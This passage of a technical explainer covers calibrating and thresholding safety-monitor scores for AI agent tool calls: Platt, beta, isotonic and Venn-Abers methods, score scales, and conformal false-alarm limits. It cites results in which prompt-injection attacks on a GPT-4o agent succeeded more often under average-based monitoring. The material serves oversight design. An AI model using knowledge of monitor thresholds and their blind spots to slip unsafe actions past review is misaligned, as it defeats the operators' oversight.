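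ln(p / (1 − p)) = a·ln(s) − b·ln(1 − s) + c.

When a and b are equal, this is Platt scaling on the log-odds. When they differ, the map can treat high and low scores differently. For example, with a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, it lowers a raw score of 99% to 91% but leaves 1% unchanged. Temperature scaling with T = 2 also lowers 99% to 91%, but it raises 1% to 9%, which could send many harmless calls to reviewers. Near 1%, the b term is close to zero, so a monitor with a low threshold depends mainly on a and c.

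*Beta calibration* (Kull, Filho and Flach, 2017) shows that this curve is as easy to fit as a logistic one, because it can be fitted by logistic regression on ln(s) and −ln(1 − s). In the paper's experiments, beta calibration beat Platt scaling for two older types of classifier, naive Bayes and AdaBoost.

### Isotonic regression, worked by hand

Isotonic regression assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. Among all non-decreasing maps, it finds the one with the lowest Brier score on the calibration set. The usual procedure is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which sorts the examples by score and averages neighbouring labels wherever they fall as the score rises.

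Suppose ten held-out calls have raw scores from 1 to 10 and the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, where 1 means unsafe. The algorithm works from left to right:

- The calls at 1 and 2 are both safe, so they keep the value 0.
- The call at 3 is unsafe but the call at 4 is safe. The algorithm pools them, and each gets 0.5.
- The calls at 5 and 6 are unsafe, but the one at 7 is safe. Pooling 6 and 7 gives 0.5, which is below the 1 at score 5, so the algorithm pools all three and each gets 2/3.
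- The calls at 8, 9 and 10 are all unsafe and keep the value 1.

A Platt fit to the same ten calls, with the softened targets, gives A = −0.32 and B = 1.31:

| Raw score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Isotonic | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Platt | 27% | 34% | 41% | 49% | 57% | 65% | 72% | 78% | 83% | 87% |

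The isotonic values can also be read from the convex hull of the ROC curve, as *Beta calibration* describes. The hull is the tightest outline that bridges the curve's dents, and each pooled block is a straight segment of it. The block from 5 to 7 contains two of the six unsafe calls and one of the four safe ones, so its segment has a slope of (2/6) / (1/4), or 4/3. This means scores in this range are 4/3 times as common among unsafe calls as among safe ones. Multiplying by the overall odds of 6 to 4 gives odds of 2 to 1, which is the 67% in the table.

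Pooling creates ties. The call at 7 ranks above the calls at 5 and 6 by raw score, but all three have the same probability after calibration. An operator who has time to review four calls would take the top three and have no basis for choosing the fourth. Raising the threshold from 66% to 68% would drop three calls from review at once. In a service with a million calls a month, tens of thousands could share one probability and be dropped together.

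Centred isotonic regression removes most of the ties by assigning each block's value to the centre of the block and drawing straight lines between the centres. In the example, the call at 5 would get 60%, because it lies three fifths of the way from the centre of the 50% block (3.5) to the centre of the 67% block (6).

A more serious problem is that isotonic regression can output 0% and 100% on very little evidence. The 100% in the table comes from three calls, all unsafe. If the true risk at those scores were only 37%, three calls would still all be unsafe about one time in twenty. The 0% comes from two safe calls, which would happen about one time in twenty even if the true risk were 78%.

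The error at the bottom of the range is more dangerous for a monitor. An operator with a 1% threshold reviews a call whether its assigned probability is 67% or 100%. But a call assigned a probability of exactly zero never justifies a review, even if it could do $5 million of damage.

In 832 experiments that Berta and colleagues ran with older types of model on tabular data, isotonic regression raised the log loss by an average of 0.16. Centred isotonic regression raised it by the same amount, so removing ties doesn't prevent the increase. The average is very uncertain (its 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to 0.33), probably because a few experiments with confident errors contribute most of it.

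### Venn-Abers prediction

Venn-Abers prediction shows this lack of evidence by reporting two probabilities. It adds the new call to the calibration set with the label "safe", runs isotonic regression and records the new call's probability, p₀. It then repeats the process with the label "unsafe" to get p₁.

If a new call scores above all ten calls in the example, labelling it safe pools it with the three unsafe calls at the top, which gives p₀ = 3/4. Labelling it unsafe gives p₁ = 1. The monitor can report a range of 75 to 100%, where isotonic regression gave 100%. For a call that scores between 4 and 5, the range is 33 to 75%, and for one that scores below all ten calls, it is 0 to 33%. With more examples at similar scores, the new call makes less difference and the range shrinks.

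Comparing a score with a cost-based threshold requires a single number, and the standard way to merge the two is

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁).

This gives 80%, 53% and 25% for the three new calls. For a top block of n unsafe calls, the formula simplifies to (n + 1) / (n + 2), which is Platt's softened target. For a bottom block of n safe calls, it simplifies to 1 / (n + 2), so the merged probability can't fall below 1% until the block has at least 99 calls.

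*Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (2015) introduces a fast version of Venn-Abers prediction. Of the method's two probabilities, the one computed with the correct label is guaranteed to be calibrated, but nobody knows in advance which one that is. The guarantee also requires that new calls resemble the calibration calls, and it doesn't extend to the merged number. An operator who would rather review too many calls than too few can compare p₁ with the threshold, which sends more calls to review where examples are scarce.

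### How many unsafe examples each method needs

The number of unsafe examples limits how precisely a calibration map can estimate risk. With n independent unsafe examples and many more safe ones, the standard error of the overall log-odds is about 1/√n. If the true risk is 1%, the 95% range is roughly 0.6 to 1.6% with 16 unsafe examples and 0.8 to 1.2% with 100.

Platt scaling uses all the examples to position a single curve, so these ranges are about as narrow as it can make them. They hold only if the slope is known and the sigmoid is the right shape. Isotonic regression estimates each block separately. If 100 unsafe examples are spread evenly over ten blocks, each block has only ten, and the range for a block with a 1% risk widens to 0.5–1.9%. Matching the precision of the single curve would take about 1,000 unsafe examples in total.

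| Method | What it fits | What it can't correct | Unsafe examples to aim for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 number | A wrong overall level | 10 or more |
| Platt scaling | 2 numbers | A plateau, or different errors at the two ends | 30 or more |
| Beta calibration | 3 numbers | A plateau in the middle | 100 or more |
| Isotonic regression | One value per block | Risk that falls as the score rises | About 1,000 |
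| Venn-Abers | Two values per new call | Risk that falls as the score rises | About 1,000 for narrow ranges |

The last column is a rough judgement based on this arithmetic. An operator who can tolerate a twofold error in the risk could use fewer.

Afrin and Shihab tested calibration with almost no data. They had eight small language models estimate the probability that an answer was correct, on tasks ranging from mathematics to summarisation. The raw estimates were bad, with an average Brier score of 0.414. Fitting a temperature to 16 labelled answers from the same task lowered the score by 0.171 on average but made it worse in 9% of cases. Platt scaling with the same 16 labels lowered it by 0.136 and made it worse in 12%.

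When a different model had written the answers, the gap was wider, at 0.155 against 0.058, with harm in 5% and 24% of cases respectively. Sixteen labels were evidently too few to fit Platt scaling's second parameter. Part of the reason may be that some Platt curves come out almost flat and give nearly the same probability to every answer, as one in five did in a related set of fits on 24 labels each. Afrin and Shihab trace the flat curves to tasks where almost all the answers were right or almost all were wrong. Agent monitors always face this imbalance because almost all calls are safe.

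Labels for a monitor also cost much more than 16 graded answers. If 0.1% of calls are unsafe, finding 16 unsafe calls by reviewing calls at random takes about 16,000 reviews, or $80,000 at the running example's $5 per review. Finding 100 costs $500,000, as much as the unsafe calls cost in a month without a monitor.

### What comparisons of the methods have found

*Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) is the classic comparison of Platt scaling and isotonic regression. In a January 2005 talk with the same title, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil described tests of seven learning algorithms on seven problems, with 2,000 models per problem. Neural networks and bagged decision trees, which average many trees trained on resampled data, gave the best probabilities before correction. Support vector machines and boosted trees were poorly calibrated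 at first, but after correction they and random forests gave the best probabilities.

The study also related each distortion to how the model works. Naive Bayes pushes its outputs towards 0 and 1 because it treats related clues as independent and so counts them twice. Random forests tend to keep their outputs away from 0 and 1 because a forest averages many trees and can output 0 only if every tree does. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* shows a forest whose outputs cluster around 0.2 and 0.9, with almost none near 0 or 1.

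These findings are still useful for the same types of model, but the good result for neural networks has not held for larger networks, such as the overconfident language models in Hu's safety tests.

Berta and colleagues provide a much larger recent comparison. Their benchmark contains 1,159 experiments with two classes, each consisting of a trained model and a dataset. They fit every calibration method on held-out predictions, test it on a further set, and measure how much the Brier score improves. The model itself stays the same, so any improvement must come from better calibration. These are the average reductions in the Brier score, multiplied by 100:

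| Method | Older tabular models (832) | Newer tabular models (314) | Image models (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.39 |
| Platt scaling on probabilities | 0.16 | 0.05 | 1.08 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.24 | 0.14 | 2.81 |
| Beta calibration | 0.34 | 0.25 | 3.17 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.23 | 0.15 | 3.02 |
| Venn-Abers | 0.28 | 0.16 | 3.48 |

Taking the log-odds before Platt scaling matters more than most choices between methods. Without it, Platt scaling drops to last place in every column of the table. The gains on tabular data are tiny, and the 95% intervals for both tabular groups include zero for every method. Image models, which are deep neural networks, gain about ten times as much.

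Berta and colleagues rank the methods by how often each one beats the others, so that a few extreme results don't determine the ranking. Quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on log-odds and beta calibration rank highest, and all three fit smooth curves with two or three parameters. Spline calibration, a smoothed nonparametric method, ranks fourth. General-purpose learning algorithms mostly did worse than methods designed for calibration, despite extra tuning. One of them improved when the researchers simplified it and forced its output to rise with the score.

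The benchmark also shows why ECE is a bad way to pick a calibration method. Sorting scores into ten equally full bins and using each bin's observed rate improved ECE more than any other method on the older tabular models. The same procedure gave the worst Brier score, worse than no calibration, because it discarded differences between scores in the same bin. Mao and colleagues chose the method with the lowest ECE out of seven for their robot predictor, which risks favouring methods that discard these differences.

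Manokhin and Grønhaug appear to reach a different conclusion. They tested 21 types of classifier on tabular data and found that Venn-Abers reduced log loss the most on average (14.2%), followed by beta calibration (13.7%) and Platt scaling (9.8%). Isotonic regression slightly increased log loss. Platt scaling helped in only 49.8% of cases, compared with 67.1% for beta calibration and 63.2% for Venn-Abers.

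Much of the disagreement arises because one study averages results and the other counts wins. Venn-Abers had fewer very bad results, which helps its average but makes little difference to its number of wins. Venn-Abers also does better in Berta and colleagues' own averages, where it reduced log loss on the older tabular models by 0.016, against 0.011 for Platt scaling on log-odds. Putting probabilities rather than log-odds into the sigmoid might also explain some of Platt scaling's poor results elsewhere.

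Both studies also found that calibration can make predictions worse. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's tests, several of the strongest classifiers usually had a lower log loss without it. Neither study covers agent actions, and Berta and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark lacks language models. A predictor that takes a few numerical features, like the one in NEXUS (which uses Platt scaling), resembles the tabular models. Probes and fine-tuned language models are neural networks and may gain more from calibration, as the image models did.

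### Choosing a method

For a monitor with between 30 and a few hundred unsafe calibration examples, Platt scaling on the log-odds with softened targets is the best starting point. It can correct both the spread and the overall level of the scores, and it never outputs exactly 0% or 100%. With fewer than 30 examples, the developer should fit only T if the average score already matches the base rate and only B if it doesn't, because a wrong level usually matters more than a wrong slope when unsafe calls are rare. With more than 100 examples, beta calibration is also worth trying.

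Isotonic regression makes sense only when there are many hundreds of unsafe examples and no smooth curve fits the reliability diagram. Even then, Venn-Abers is the safer choice, since it uses the same flexible fit but doesn't assign probabilities of 0 or 1 based on a handful of calls. The developer should compare any method's output with the uncorrected score on the test set, using log loss or the Brier score, and drop the correction if it doesn't help.

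If a plateau in a monitor's reliability diagram appears again on fresh tasks, that would be enough reason to abandon the sigmoid for that monitor. The general preference for smooth curves would be wrong if isotonic regression or Venn-Abers had lower loss in tests on real agent actions, with realistic base rates and the same few unsafe examples for every method. These tests should focus on risks near the alarm threshold, because a method can have the best average score and still give inaccurate probabilities around 1%.

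## Putting the probability on a scale from 0 to 100

A calibration map might give a tool call a 0.4% chance of being unsafe, but many monitors display a whole number from 0 to 100. Any conversion that rises with the probability leaves the alarms unchanged, as long as the operator converts the threshold in the same way and compares the score with it before rounding. The choice of scale does affect what people conclude from the number.

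### Linear, log-odds and percentile scales

The linear scale multiplies the probability by 100. A call that scores 40 is twice as likely to be unsafe as one that scores 20, and the average score of a group of calls is the percentage of them that should be unsafe. But most scores are close to 0. In the running example, the average probability is 0.1%, so nearly every call rounds to 0, and the 1% threshold is a score of 1.

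The same problem arises in software security with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a known software flaw. In the paper that introduced it, *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), 76% of the estimates were 2% or less. Romanosky and Jacobs write in *Probability, Percentiles, and Binning* that people find it hard to judge how much more threatening a probability of 0.115 is than one of 0.087.

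A log-odds scale spreads out the small probabilities. One version is

score = 50 + 50 × ln(p / (1 − p)) / 9.21,

where 9.21 is the log-odds of 99.99%. The score runs from 0 at a probability of 0.01% to 100 at 99.99%, and the monitor cuts off anything beyond those limits. Every 12.5 points multiply the odds by ten.

This scale is easy to misread because scores are not proportional to risk. A score of 25 means a 1% risk, while a score of 50 means a 50% risk, or 99 times the odds. Averaging scores can also understate the average risk. For example, two calls with risks of 0.1% and 50% have an average risk of 25%, but their average score is 31, which corresponds to a risk of 3%.

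Lenders use a log-odds scale for credit scores. They fix the score at some reference odds and then choose the "points to double the odds". If 600 points stand for 30 good borrowers per defaulter and 20 points double the odds, then 620 points stand for 60 to 1 and 640 for 120 to 1. The designer of a monitor could put the 1% threshold at 50 and double the odds every 5 points:

score = 50 + 5 × log₂(99p / (1 − p)).

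Alarms would then start at 50, and a score of 60 would mean odds four times those at the threshold. But the whole scale would move whenever the operator changed the threshold.

| Probability | Linear | Log-odds | 5 points to double the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 12.5 | 33 |
| 1% | 1 | 25 | 50 |
| 10% | 10 | 38 | 67 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 83 |
| 90% | 90 | 62 | 99 |

Log-odds also make a score easier to explain when the predictor is a logistic regression, because each clue adds a fixed number of points. The 2019 version of EPSS starts at −6.18 and adds 2.44 if the flaw is in a Microsoft product, 2.00 if an attack tool already includes the exploit, and other amounts for other clues. The sum for BlueKeep, a flaw in Microsoft's Remote Desktop, is 2.98, which corresponds to a probability of 95%. The attack-tool clue always adds 11 points on the log-odds scale above. On the linear scale,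 it adds 5 points for a flaw that starts at 0.8% and 38 points for one that starts at 50%.

A percentile rank is the share of calls with the same score or a lower one. It shows how unusual a call is, but not how risky. In the running example, 10,000 calls a month rank above the 99th percentile, but only 1,000 of all the month's calls are unsafe. Even with a perfect ranking, nine in ten of the calls above the 99th percentile would be safe.

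The security company CrowdStrike makes this mistake when it describes flaws in the 90th to 100th EPSS percentile as "extremely likely to be exploited". Romanosky and Jacobs give "15.3% (92nd)" as a sample score, meaning a 15.3% probability of exploitation in the next 30 days and a rank in the 92nd percentile. A flaw with that score falls in CrowdStrike's top band but is unlikely to be exploited in that time.

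Percentiles also change with traffic. If 20,000 of a million calls score above a certain call, that call is at the 98th percentile. If a new batch job then adds a million harmless calls with lower scores, the same call moves to the 99th percentile without becoming any riskier. Percentiles also depend on the comparison group. Risk Based Prioritization's *Applying EPSS to your environment* points out that a flaw at the 60th percentile overall could be at the 90th within one organisation. Percentiles are most useful to a team with fixed review capacity, which can review the top 1% whatever the scores are.

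### Likelihood and severity

Software security keeps likelihood and severity in separate scores. EPSS covers likelihood, and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". EPSS is also incomplete because it doesn't estimate the impact of an attack, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes. The two scores can be correlated, but *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) emphasizes that a high score on one doesn't guarantee a high score on the other. CrowdStrike compares a flaw that has a CVSS score of 9.8 and an EPSS score of 0.02 with another that has a CVSS score of 6.5 and an EPSS score of 0.76.

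Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested what happens when an organisation can examine only 5% of new flaws and picks them by either EPSS or CVSS score. Among flaws published between March and December 2025, 40 later entered the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The EPSS list contained 16 of them and the CVSS list five. For early 2026, the EPSS list contained three out of 11 and the CVSS list four, too few to favour either score.

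Averaging likelihood and severity hides the difference that matters. Suppose a monitor scores both from 0 to 100 and displays the average:

- One call has a 95% chance of posting a draft in the wrong internal channel, with a severity of 25.
- Another has a 25% chance of wiping a production database, with a severity of 95.

Both calls get a blended score of 60. If the stray post would cost $4 and the lost database $50,000, their expected losses are $3.80 and $12,500. If a review costs $5, the operator should let the post through and stop the deletion for review.

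Multiplying the two scores doesn't help, because 95 × 25 equals 25 × 95. The 2019 EPSS paper calls it "faulty" to multiply a probability by a CVSS score, because CVSS is an ordinal scale. A flaw rated 8 is worse than one rated 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplication makes sense once severity is an amount of loss:

expected loss = p × L,

or the sum of such products if a call could go wrong in several ways. A call with a 1% chance of a $500 loss and a 0.01% chance of a $1,000,000 loss has an expected loss of $5 + $100. If reviews always work, the operator can compare this total with the $5 review cost instead of setting a separate threshold for each tool.

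An operator who can't put a price on the harm can still show the probability and severity scores side by side. FIRST runs both EPSS, which scores the probability that a software flaw will be exploited, and CVSS, which scores its severity. Its *What is EPSS?* plots the two scores against each other. It gives low priority to mild flaws that are unlikely to be exploited. For mild flaws that are likely to be exploited, it recommends more research, since attackers may be able to chain them together.

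Expected loss counts a single loss of $1,000,000 the same as 2,000 losses of $500, which is wrong for an operator who couldn't survive the large one. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, argue that averages hide rare, extreme failures. Their monitor samples 200 possible outputs for an agent's next step and judges the step by the worst 5%. When they used an average instead, the success rate of direct prompt-injection attacks on a GPT-4o agent rose from 40% to 72%. But an average is never higher than the mean of the worst 5%, so it lets more steps through under the same risk budget. A tighter budget might have closed part of the gap. A simpler precaution is to keep the expected-loss rule and add a separate limit on the probability of a ruinous loss.

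### Weighted indexes and stated ratings

Some scores resemble these but aren't fitted to outcomes. Palo Alto Networks' *Risk Severity Calculations* describes an index for whole agents, in which each type of risk detected adds 100 points if critical, 50 if high, 25 if medium and 10 if low. Two medium risks and one low risk total 60, as do one high risk and one low risk. The total can go well past 100. Totals from 25 to 74 count as medium and those from 75 to 149 as high, so an agent with one high risk is labeled "medium", while one with three medium risks is labeled "high".

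For a platform with many agents, Palo Alto Networks takes an average that gives a critical agent 64 times the weight of a low-risk one. With 300 low-risk agents at 10 and two critical agents at 180, the formula produces a score of 60.8, which is only "medium". (The company's worked example arrives at 141.6 because its numerator counts five critical agents instead of two.) The company offers the index as a way to set priorities, which doesn't require a probability. But an operator can't derive an alarm threshold from it, because the index doesn't link a score of 60 to a frequency of harm.

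A language model's stated rating has the same limitation. Pan and colleagues ask GPT-5-mini to rate each tool call from 0 to 1. Their prompt defines 0 to 0.3 as safe operations "with minimal potential impact" and 0.85 to 1 as dangerous ones with severe impact, so the rating mixes likelihood with severity. They combine it with a hand-set penalty formula, which assigns 0.4 points to a plain search but at least 38.9 to an email sent to an outside address through a tool called "send_email", however routine the message.

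*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that scores an agent's actions from 0 to 3, with 3 the safest. The score reflects both likelihood and severity, so a 1 doesn't show which of them is the problem. This matters little for the paper's test, which counts only a 3 as a pass.

A stated rating can still serve as the raw score for a calibration map. The developer has the model rate every call in the calibration set, using the same prompt and settings as the live monitor, and compares the ratings with the labels. In this invented example, the model uses only four ratings for 100,000 calls, of which 100 are unsafe:

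| Stated rating | Calls | Unsafe calls | Calibrated probability | Log-odds score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90,000 | 9 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 30 | 8,000 | 16 | 0.2% | 16 |
| 60 | 1,500 | 30 | 2% | 29 |
| 90 | 500 | 45 | 9% | 37 |

A rating of 60 corresponds to a 2% probability that the call is unsafe. With a 1% threshold, the operator would review the 2,000 calls rated 60 or 90 and find 75 of the 100 unsafe ones.

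If the ratings take many values, Platt scaling gives a smoother map. The developer can use the raw rating as the input, which assumes that each extra point multiplies the odds by the same factor. Alternatively, the developer can divide the rating by 100 and convert it to log-odds. This requires first changing ratings of 0 and 100 to values such as 0.5 and 99.5, because their log-odds are infinite. The developer can compare the two options on a test set to see which works better.

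A logistic regression that combines the rating with other features, such as whether the action is irreversible, could also separate some of the 1,500 calls rated 60. Any change to the prompt or the model requires a new map, because a rating of 60 may no longer correspond to a 2% probability.

### Rounding, bands and labels

Rounding can hide whether a risk is above or below a threshold. On the linear scale, a displayed 1 covers risks from 0.5% to 1.5%. If the operator reviews every call that shows a 1, some of those $5 reviews will prevent as little as $2.50 of expected loss. On the log-odds scale, a displayed 25 covers only 0.90% to 1.08%.

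Coarse scores also create ties. In the 2025 test by Martinuz and Ceravolo, 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list went to flaws that scored exactly 9.8. The researchers broke the tie by taking the earliest published first. In the early 2026 test, 1,434 flaws tied for the last 589 places, and all 589 went to flaws published by 11 February. One published on 11 March missed the list and was later added to the catalogue of exploited flaws. A monitor that sends tied calls to reviewers in order of arrival could likewise use up their time early in the day.

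Named bands are a coarser form of rounding. CVSS labels scores from 7.0 "high" and those from 9.0 "critical", but EPSS has no labels. Romanosky and Jacobs object that there is no correct place for the boundaries. A cut-off at 0.5 puts 0.499 and 0.501 in different bands, just as it does 0.001 and 0.999. Labels also vary between systems, so a 70 out of 100 would be "high" in CVSS and in the prompt by Pan and colleagues, but "medium" in the Palo Alto Networks index.

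Bands work better when each one corresponds to a response and the boundaries are calculated from expected costs. In the earlier example with automatic verification and human approval, the cut-offs were 0.17% and 2.4%, or about 15 and 30 on the log-odds scale. The monitor could label the bands "allow", "verify" and "ask a human". This answers much of the objection that boundaries are arbitrary, because the two neighbouring responses have the same expected cost at each cut-off, so a call that falls just on the wrong side adds almost nothing to the operator's expected cost.

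On any scale, the display should also state the event, the time horizon, the population and the date of calibration. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, points out in its discussion of EPSS that the phrase "the probability that" is incomplete on its own. A score's horizon can also change while its name stays the same. The 2019 version of EPSS estimated the chance that a flaw would be exploited within 12 months of its publication, while the current version estimates the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days.

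The date matters because a new model can change the scores overnight. Version 5 of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026. That day, the score for one flaw rose from 0.09% to 0.69%, according to cvelogic's history of it, *CVE-2026-5613*. The history doesn't include a cause, but the timing suggests that the rise came from the new model rather than from greater danger.

Romanosky and Jacobs recommend showing the probability as a percentage with the percentile beside it. For an agent monitor, a full label might read "1.8% chance of unauthorised data loss within 24 hours (98th percentile of coding-agent calls, calibrated September 2026)".

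## The second view: leave the score alone and calibrate the alarm threshold

Suppose the reviewers in the running example can examine about 10,000 calls a month. To choose which 10,000 to send them, the operator only needs to know which calls are riskier. The same calls get reviewed whether the last one on the list has a 1% or a 3% chance of being unsafe. The second view therefore treats the score as a ranking and uses the labelled data to set the alarm threshold so that the false-alarm rate stays within a budget.

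The best argument for this view is that operators can get the data it needs. Finding 299 safe calls costs about $1,500, compared with $80,000 for 16 unsafe ones, and 299 are enough to keep the false-alarm rate under 1% with 95% confidence. The operator doesn't need to know the base rate or how much harm an unsafe call does, both of which are hard to estimate. The limit also holds whether the score is a probability, a distance from a boundary or a language model's rating out of ten. A bad predictor will catch fewer unsafe calls, but it won't push false alarms over the limit. A wave of attacks won't either, as long as the safe calls stay the same, because the false-alarm rate depends only on safe calls.

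### Why calibration leaves the alarms unchanged

Let g be a strictly increasing calibration map, which means that g(a) > g(b) exactly when a > b. A call with raw score s triggers an alarm at threshold t when s > t, and this happens exactly when

g(s) > g(t).

So a monitor that compares raw scores with t stops the same calls as one that compares calibrated probabilities with g(t). The two have the same false-alarm and detection rates at every threshold, so their ROC curves are identical.

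A budget also leads to the same alarms with or without calibration, because the operator applies it by counting. If the budget allows ten alarms among 1,000 safe calibration calls, the threshold is the eleventh-highest safe score. A strictly increasing calibration method keeps the calls in the same order, so the same call is still eleventh, and its calibrated probability becomes the new threshold. Platt scaling and temperature scaling are strictly increasing in normal use, as is beta calibration when a and b are positive. For an operator who sets the threshold from a budget, the only benefit of these methods is that the displayed score is more meaningful.

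Isotonic regression is different because it creates ties, giving every call in a pooled block the same probability. Suppose that 5,000 of the month's safe calls score above a pooled block and 20,000 fall inside it. A 1% budget allows 9,990 false alarms. With isotonic probabilities, the operator can include the whole block and get 25,000 false alarms, or leave it out and use only about half the budget. The simplest remedy is to break ties by raw score, which lets the operator set the threshold inside the block.

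Ties can also make the ranking look better than it is. In the earlier ten-call example of isotonic regression, the raw scores rank the unsafe call higher in 20 of the 24 pairs of an unsafe and a safe call, for an AUROC of 0.83. Pooling turns three of the four wrongly ordered pairs into ties, which raises the AUROC to 0.90. But isotonic regression decided which calls to pool using the same labels used to compute the AUROC, so the gain is weak evidence of better ranking on new calls.

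The proof assumes that every call goes through the same map. If a developer fits one map for shell commands and another for emails, a command with a raw score of 0.6 might have a 4% risk and an email with a raw score of 0.7 only 0.5%. Calibration then reorders the calls and could improve the ranking. A defender of the second view could instead set a separate threshold for each tool, but would have to divide the allowed false alarms among the tools. To catch the most unsafe calls with that number of false alarms, the risk at the threshold should be the same for every tool, and the operator can't check that without estimating the risk.

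### From a simple quantile to conformal risk control

The eleventh-highest score in the example above is a quantile threshold. It gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 1% on the 1,000 safe calibration calls, but a slightly higher average rate on new ones. If a new safe call comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,001 positions above, between and below the calibration scores. Eleven of those positions are above the threshold, so the average false-alarm rate on new calls is 11/1,001, or 1.10%. With only 100 calibration calls, the same method puts the threshold at the second-highest score, and the average rate is 2/101, or 1.98%, almost twice the budget.

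Conformal risk control corrects this. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to scores for which high means safe. For a score for which high means risky, the rule is to choose the lowest threshold t that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × R(t) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of safe calibration cases, R(t) is the share of them that score above t, and α is the limit on false alarms. The lowest threshold that meets the limit is the best choice because it catches the most unsafe calls. Unsafe calibration cases don't count towards n, since the limit concerns only safe ones.

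If k safe cases score above the threshold, the left side of the formula equals (k + 1)/(n + 1). This is the false-alarm rate we would get by adding the next safe call to the calibration set and counting it as a false alarm. With 1,000 safe cases and a 1% limit, k can be at most 9, so the threshold moves up from the eleventh-highest score to the tenth-highest. The average false-alarm rate is then 10/1,001, just under 1%.

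Even with k = 0, the left side is 1/(n + 1), so a 5% limit requires at least 19 safe cases. With 18, no threshold within the observed range of scores meets the limit, and the monitor can't raise any alarms. With 19, the threshold is the highest safe score in the calibration set.

The rule limits the average false-alarm rate over many possible calibration sets, but an operator has only one. With 19 safe cases and a 5% limit, there is a 38% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 5% and a 14% chance that it is above 10%. Even with 1,000 cases and a 1% limit, the true rate will be above 1% about 46% of the time, though usually not by much, because its standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points.

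### Making the limit hold with 95% confidence

An operator who wants more certainty can calculate the risk of an unlucky calibration set. Suppose that the threshold is the (k + 1)th-highest safe score, so k safe cases lie above it. Somewhere on the scale is a point that cuts off exactly the top 1% of all safe calls. The chosen threshold is too low only if it falls below this point, and that happens only if k or fewer of the n calibration cases lie above the point. The number of cases above it follows a binomial distribution, so the operator needs

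P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k) ≤ δ,

where δ is the accepted chance of failure, such as 5%. Statisticians call this an order-statistic bound, because the threshold is a particular place in a sorted list. For k = 0, the condition is (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, which gives the minimum sample sizes:

| Limit on false alarms | Safe cases needed for the limit to hold on average | Safe cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
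| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

Schirmer and colleagues also have a high-confidence version, which calculates an upper bound on the false-alarm rate at each threshold and picks the most sensitive threshold whose bound is within the limit. They use a general-purpose bound, but because an alarm either happens or doesn't, the binomial calculation is exact and slightly less cautious.

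Confidence reduces the number of alarms, and therefore the number of unsafe calls caught. These are the average false-alarm rates on new calls for a 1% limit:

| Safe calibration cases | Simple quantile | Conformal risk control | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.98% | 0.99% | Not possible |
| 299 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 1.10% | 1.00% | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 1.01% | 1.00% | 0.84% |

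With 299 cases, the operator has the promised confidence but uses only a third of the budget. The threshold also depends entirely on the highest-scoring safe call, so one odd call or labelling mistake can move it a lot. With several thousand cases, the methods differ little. At $5 per review, 10,000 cases cost $50,000, which is less than the cost of 16 unsafe cases.

Much of that labelling may be unnecessary. Among 10,000 random calls from the running example, about ten are unsafe. If the operator treats all 10,000 as safe, conformal risk control allows 99 of them to score above the threshold. Some of those 99 will probably be unsafe calls, so the threshold will be slightly higher than it needs to be. The limit on false alarms still holds, but the monitor misses a few more unsafe calls than it would with perfect labels.

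These sample sizes mean little if the safe calls in deployment differ from those in the calibration set, as they may when an agent starts on new kinds of tasks. Repeated calls from one task also don't count as independent cases. False alarms add up over a long task, so with a 1% limit per call, more than 1% of tasks can have a false alarm.

### How the thresholds did in tests

Schirmer and colleagues tested whether such simple thresholds can compete with more complicated monitors. In their first experiment, "unsafe" meant an incorrect answer to a problem from MATH, a dataset of mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B-Instruct solved 26%. A third model labeled each solution by comparing its final answer with the correct one. The score came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge the steps of a mathematical solution. The monitor raised at most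 one alarm per solution, at the first step whose score crossed the threshold.

They compared the average and high-confidence versions of the threshold with two versions of a method called e-valuator. Both e-valuator versions train a separate classifier for each step to estimate how much more likely the scores so far would be in an incorrect solution than in a correct one. The "anytime" version raises an alarm when that ratio reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% limit. The "PAC" version (for "probably approximately correct") uses additional correct solutions to choose a less cautious cut-off.

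Both simple thresholds and the PAC version kept false alarms within their limits. The anytime version has the strictest theoretical guarantee of the four, but it exceeded its limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. Its guarantee assumes exact ratios, which the classifiers only estimate. At low limits, the anytime version also caught the most incorrect solutions, partly because it raised more alarms than it should have. The PAC version caught about as many incorrect solutions as the high-confidence threshold, and the average version caught more than the high-confidence one.

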